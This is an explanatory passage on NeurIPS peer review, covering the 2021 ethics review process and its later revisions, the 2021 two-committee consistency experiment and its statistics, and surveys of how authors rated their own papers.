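Ethics reviewers could not reject a paper. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair weighed their comments with everything else, and in many cases the ethics reviewers had asked only for a fuller discussion of harms or limitations. The ethics review chairs and program chairs decided the few serious cases. They accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected another because its authors could not realistically make the changes before the final version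 was due. As a program chair, Wortman Vaughan shared responsibility for that decision. The separate datasets and benchmarks track, which the organizers had at first left out of the ethics review, also rejected a paper partly on ethical grounds.

### Finding the right papers

The organizers' biggest problem was that reviewers did not know which papers to flag. In 97 percent of cases only one of a paper's reviewers had flagged it, and eight papers had more than one flag. That year's consistency experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, gives a better test of whether reviewers agreed. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had three in common. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers were probably responding to something real. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a one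 in seven chance of flagging it too.

Reviewers flagged some papers for reasons that had little to do with ethics, such as badly presented results or suspected plagiarism. Plagiarism was a matter for the program chairs, but the organizers had listed it on the form by mistake. NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions. It rejected only one flagged paper formally on ethical grounds, so the gap may partly reflect reviewers' habit of flagging papers they disliked.

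The ethics reviewers also often disagreed with each other. The published percentages imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35 percent, and the reviewers disagreed about whether there was one in about 26 percent. In roughly another third of cases, counted separately, they disagreed about whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. The organizers did not expect perfect agreement but thought clearer guidance might help.

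Late in the process, the program chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that the reviewers had missed. Some were about surveillance or generating faces and voices. Others used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organizers could not estimate how many more such papers both the reviewers and the search had missed.

### "Educational, not prohibitive"

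The organizers called the ethics reviews "educational, not prohibitive" and wrote that they wanted to prompt reflection, not to police submissions. The process was clearly not prohibitive, since it led to one main-track rejection among 9,122 submissions. This also partly answers the worry that ethics reviewers would suppress research they disliked.

The evidence on whether ethics review educated anyone is mixed. Liu and colleagues read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. The organizers hoped for results like that of one team, which agreed to replace Tiny Images, a withdrawn collection of small pictures, and explained that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had.

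Most of the advice was mild. Reviewers recommended adding material to the paper in two thirds of the reviews and removing some in 6 percent. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in about half of the reviews, and to do something to reduce the harm in only 27 percent. Nobody checked whether authors had kept their promises unless the acceptance was conditional. The sample leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews were not public, and their authors may have been less receptive.

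Liu and colleagues also studied a random sample of 231 impact statements from 2021. Only 11 percent proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2 percent had put one into practice, so it is fair to conclude that most authors who named a risk went no further. In 14 percent, authors attributed possible harm to malicious users. Others left it to practitioners to take care, deferred the matter to future work, or wrote that their paper only shared the problems of its whole subfield. Liu and colleagues suggested that writing such statements might strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are beyond their control. This is a guess, because they did not measure what authors believed before and after writing them.

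### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 arrangement, including the compulsory checklist and the ninth page, has largely survived, and answering "no" to a checklist question is still usually acceptable. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that a section on broader impacts was not required and referred them to the 2021 chairs' blog post for the reasoning behind the checklist. In 2024 the conference tested an AI assistant that checked papers against the checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reported that more than 70 percent of the authors surveyed found it useful, though authors had volunteered all 234 papers in the trial.

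NeurIPS adopted several of the 2021 recommendations within a year. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organizers again searched for keywords such as "facial recognition", passed plagiarism cases to the program chairs and published a list of withdrawn datasets. They also included the datasets track in ethics review from the start, which proved worthwhile. Reviewers flagged 81 papers there, and 31 had confirmed ethical issues. Four were serious enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

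Guidance for reviewers was slower to improve. In 2022 reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers for ethics review but named no specific issue in 115 of them. The ethics chairs had to check those 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical problem in 103.

The 2026 rules are much more specific about when to flag a paper. Under the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers should request an ethics review only for a concern that would justify rejection if it proved true. They choose from eight areas, including research on human subjects, deception and harassment, and environmental impact. Plagiarism is not among them. Reviewers who are already sure of a problem should take it to the area chair instead. Those who flag a paper for a major concern should not lower its score before the ethics review.

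Ethics reviewers now take up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July, according to the call for volunteers from NeurIPS (2026). One of the two chairs, Stephanie Hyland, works at Microsoft Research. As before, ethics reviewers only advise, and the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds. In the rare cases where they have done so, the authors got detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

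NeurIPS still describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, but it now has firmer rules. A Code of Ethics, which began as a provisional draft in 2022, bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication if it later finds a violation.

Outsiders now find it harder to study how well these measures work. Liu and colleagues could read the ethics reviews of every accepted paper from 2021, but authors now choose whether to make the reviews of their accepted papers public.

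## 2021: testing whether two committees reach the same decisions

In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of those papers. By 2021 annual submissions had grown more than fivefold, and more than 9,000 people took part in reviewing. Wortman Vaughan and the other three program chairs repeated the test to find out whether decisions had become less consistent as the conference grew. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reported the results that December, and the four chairs published a fuller analysis, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, in 2023.

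In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of its 9,122 submissions and ran its whole review process on OpenReview, an online peer-review platform, for the first time. For the experiment, the OpenReview team copied the papers and divided the reviewers between the copies. The Foundation Board later gave OpenReview $500,000 and called it "the backbone of peer review" for the conference, according to NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure*.

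### How the test worked

The chairs picked 10 percent of the submissions at random and assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. The OpenReview team then copied each of these papers and randomly split its area chairs and reviewers between the two copies. Filling one committee before the other would probably have given the first better-qualified reviewers. The two area chairs answered to different senior area chairs, and reviewers who joined late to review one copy could not see the other. The committees did not know about the experiment.

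The chairs had to tell authors with duplicated papers about the experiment, because these authors would receive two sets of reviews. They did so just before the reviews came out, and asked the authors to answer each set independently and keep the experiment confidential. By then 8,765 submissions remained under review, including 882 of the duplicated ones, and the chairs based their analysis on those 882.

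A duplicated paper was accepted if either committee recommended it, unless it had a "fatal flaw". Four papers were rejected for such flaws. For two others, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, so they jointly set conditions for acceptance, and both papers were eventually accepted. The rule added 92 papers to the program, about 4 percent of the total.

### The two ways of counting disagreement

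The chairs' published totals imply the following breakdown. Papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews (118 of them) are part of the 882.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 107 + 96 = 203 papers, or 23.0 percent. For comparison, the chairs calculated how often two committees deciding at random would disagree. If each accepts a paper with probability p, the chance that the first accepts it and the second rejects it is p(1−p), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree with probability 2p(1−p). At the experiment's average acceptance rate of 22.7 percent, this is 35.1 percent. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than random ones would have.

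The chairs also reported that the other committee would have rejected 50.6 percent of accepted papers. This is the same 203 disagreements as a share of the 401 acceptances the two committees issued (206 + 195). The 23.0 percent is lower because it also counts the 580 papers that neither committee accepted, which make up most of the sample.

For someone who wants to know how much a NeurIPS acceptance reveals about a paper, 50.6 percent is the more useful number. Random committees would have scored 77.3 percent on the same measure. Rejections were more stable, since a rejected paper had only a 14.9 percent chance of acceptance by the other committee. (The same pairs of committees agreed much less often on which papers to flag for ethics review.)

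In 2014 the committees had disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9 percent), compared with the 37.5 percent expected by chance. The other committee would have rejected 49.5 percent of the accepted papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become more or less noisy as the conference grew. That conclusion is fair, but the 2014 sample was small. Its margin of error is about seven percentage points in either direction, so a moderate change in consistency could have gone undetected.

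### Borderline papers and real mistakes

Two committees can disagree without either making a mistake. When a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, many papers near the cutoff are about equally good. Area chairs had noted whether each of their recommendations was firm or could move up or down. When the program chairs excluded disagreements that a small shift would have removed, the rate fell from 23 to 16 percent.

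The chairs also asked the area chairs and senior area chairs to look at the other committee's reviews and explain why the decisions differed. They received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers, but from both committees on only 18. In 48 percent of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 percent, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. The people who answered may have been more careful than those who didn't.

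The objection about borderline papers explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. In some cases, experts differed over how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee made a mistake by missing an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other committee found. The experiment could not detect mistakes that both committees made, because it measured only whether they agreed.

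Authors may have made the disagreement look somewhat larger than it was by favoring one copy of their paper. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores, and in 50 cases authors commented only on that copy. The other copies probably did worse as a result, which might explain why the duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the other papers still under review. The rates were 22.7 percent and 25.8 percent, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

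A smaller problem with the 16 percent figure is that area chairs who changed a decision late sometimes forgot to update their note on whether the decision could change. Nine rejected papers, for example, were still marked as if they could be "bumped down".

### Would a stricter conference be more consistent?

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few as "spotlights" or "orals", the highest category. In 2021 there were 260 spotlights and 55 orals. The chairs used these categories to estimate what would happen if the conference accepted only its best papers.

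The committees rarely agreed on which papers should be spotlights or orals. Among the 882 duplicated papers, one set of committees chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common. If NeurIPS had accepted only spotlights and orals, the other committee would have rejected 48 of the 54 selections, or 89 percent. Many of these papers would still have been posters under the real rules, but the other committee rejected 26 of the 48 spotlights outright, about the same rate as for accepted papers in general.

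Part of this result is arithmetic, because two random selections hardly overlap when committees accept very few papers. At this acceptance rate, chance alone would give 97 percent. But the committees' advantage over chance also shrank, from 35 percent for the actual decisions to about 8 percent for spotlights and orals. The 8 percent is based on the published counts. The chairs put it at 3 percent, which does not quite fit those counts but leads to the same conclusion.

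Smaller changes would have had smaller effects. If the conference had also rejected the posters that area chairs were willing to move down, the advantage over chance would have dropped to 25 percent. If it had accepted the rejected papers that they were willing to move up, the advantage would have stayed at 35 percent. The chairs concluded that a much more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, while one that accepted more papers might not be noticeably fairer. These are estimates, and committees that actually had to choose the top 3 percent might compare the best papers more carefully than they did in 2021.

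The 2014 chairs had found a similar weakness when they followed up that year's submissions seven years later. Reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected ones. Reviewers were apparently better at recognizing weak papers than at picking out the best. Beygelzimer and colleagues advised authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection, since it might reveal "more about the review process than the paper".

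### What authors thought of their own papers

The 2021 program chairs also surveyed that year's authors with Charvi Rastogi, Nihar Shah and others. Shortly after the submission deadline, they asked authors how likely each of their papers was to be accepted (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022, *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*). The question included a reminder that NeurIPS had accepted about 21 percent of submissions over the previous four years. The median answer was 70 percent, nearly three times that year's actual acceptance rate.

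Low predictions were quite accurate. Above 35 percent, though, predictions were unrelated to whether the paper was accepted, and more than 5 percent of the answers gave a paper a 100 percent chance. Women's predictions were very slightly less accurate than men's. The survey covered only 26.7 percent of author-paper pairs. Some authors may also have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to a reviewer or co-author, despite assurances that they would not.

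Authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34 percent of the time. This does not necessarily mean that peer review failed, because co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed with each other almost as often, 32 percent of the time. Random rankings would have disagreed half the time.

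Rastogi and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that every paper has a single "true quality" for reviewers to discover. If some papers don't, no review process could make two committees agree completely. The evidence is suggestive, but co-authors could disagree for other reasons. For instance, each may favor the paper they worked on more, or the two papers may be close in quality.

Over 30 percent of authors who answered about a rejected paper had a higher opinion of it after reading the reviews. The response rate for that part of the survey was only 12.3 percent, so the true share could be quite different.

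The disagreement between co-authors also raised doubts about a proposal that Weijie Su had made in 2021. He suggested asking authors to rank their own submissions and adjusting the review scores to fit, on the assumption that authors know their own papers best. Later evidence is more favorable to the idea. Su, Collina and colleagues (2026), in *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, collected rankings from 1,342 authors at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest received about twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest. The most cited paper was its authors' first choice, but reviewers had scored it below those authors' other submissions.

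The two studies do not contradict each other, because authors' rankings can be useful even if co-authors often disagree. Su and colleagues found that these rankings were only slightly better than review scores at predicting which papers would be cited most. Of the picks based on authors' rankings, 31.8 percent were right, compared with 30.7 percent for review scores. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. The group has since run a similar experiment at NeurIPS 2025, but those papers need time to collect citations.

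### Consistency since 2021

NeurIPS does not appear to have repeated the two-committee test since 2021, although submissions have more than doubled. The 2025 program chairs, who had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, wrote in their account for NeurIPS that growth makes reviewing noisier. They had to recruit more first-time area chairs, and some fast-growing subjects had too few experienced reviewers. Because some researchers had used bidding to help their friends, the chairs also relied less on reviewers' bids for papers and more on OpenReview's matching software, which they thought had probably added a different kind of noise.

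The 2025 chairs were still optimistic that their decisions had met the standards of earlier years, citing the steady acceptance rate and the general match between scores and decisions. Neither is good evidence of consistency, because two committees can each accept a quarter of the papers and choose different ones, as happened in 2014 and 2021, even if each follows its own reviewers' scores. The chairs had better evidence that they had not rejected good papers for lack of space, since they accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold.

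For 2026, NeurIPS tried to bring area chairs' standards closer together. It planned to give each one papers from a single subject where possible, and to hold discussions before the submission deadline about what counts as good work in each field. Area chairs who neglect their duties may have their own submissions rejected or be unable to take part in future years. These measures could reduce disagreements over the value of a contribution and catch some careless mistakes, but they are unlikely to make decisions on borderline papers much more consistent.

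The 2026 conference also has a randomized experiment on reviewing. According to NeurIPS, volunteer reviewers work either without AI or with one of two versions of an AI assistant, which differ in how much guidance they give reviewers on using the assistant. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which of the three conditions each was written under. The results may show whether AI helps people write better reviews, but not whether a second committee would have made the same decision.
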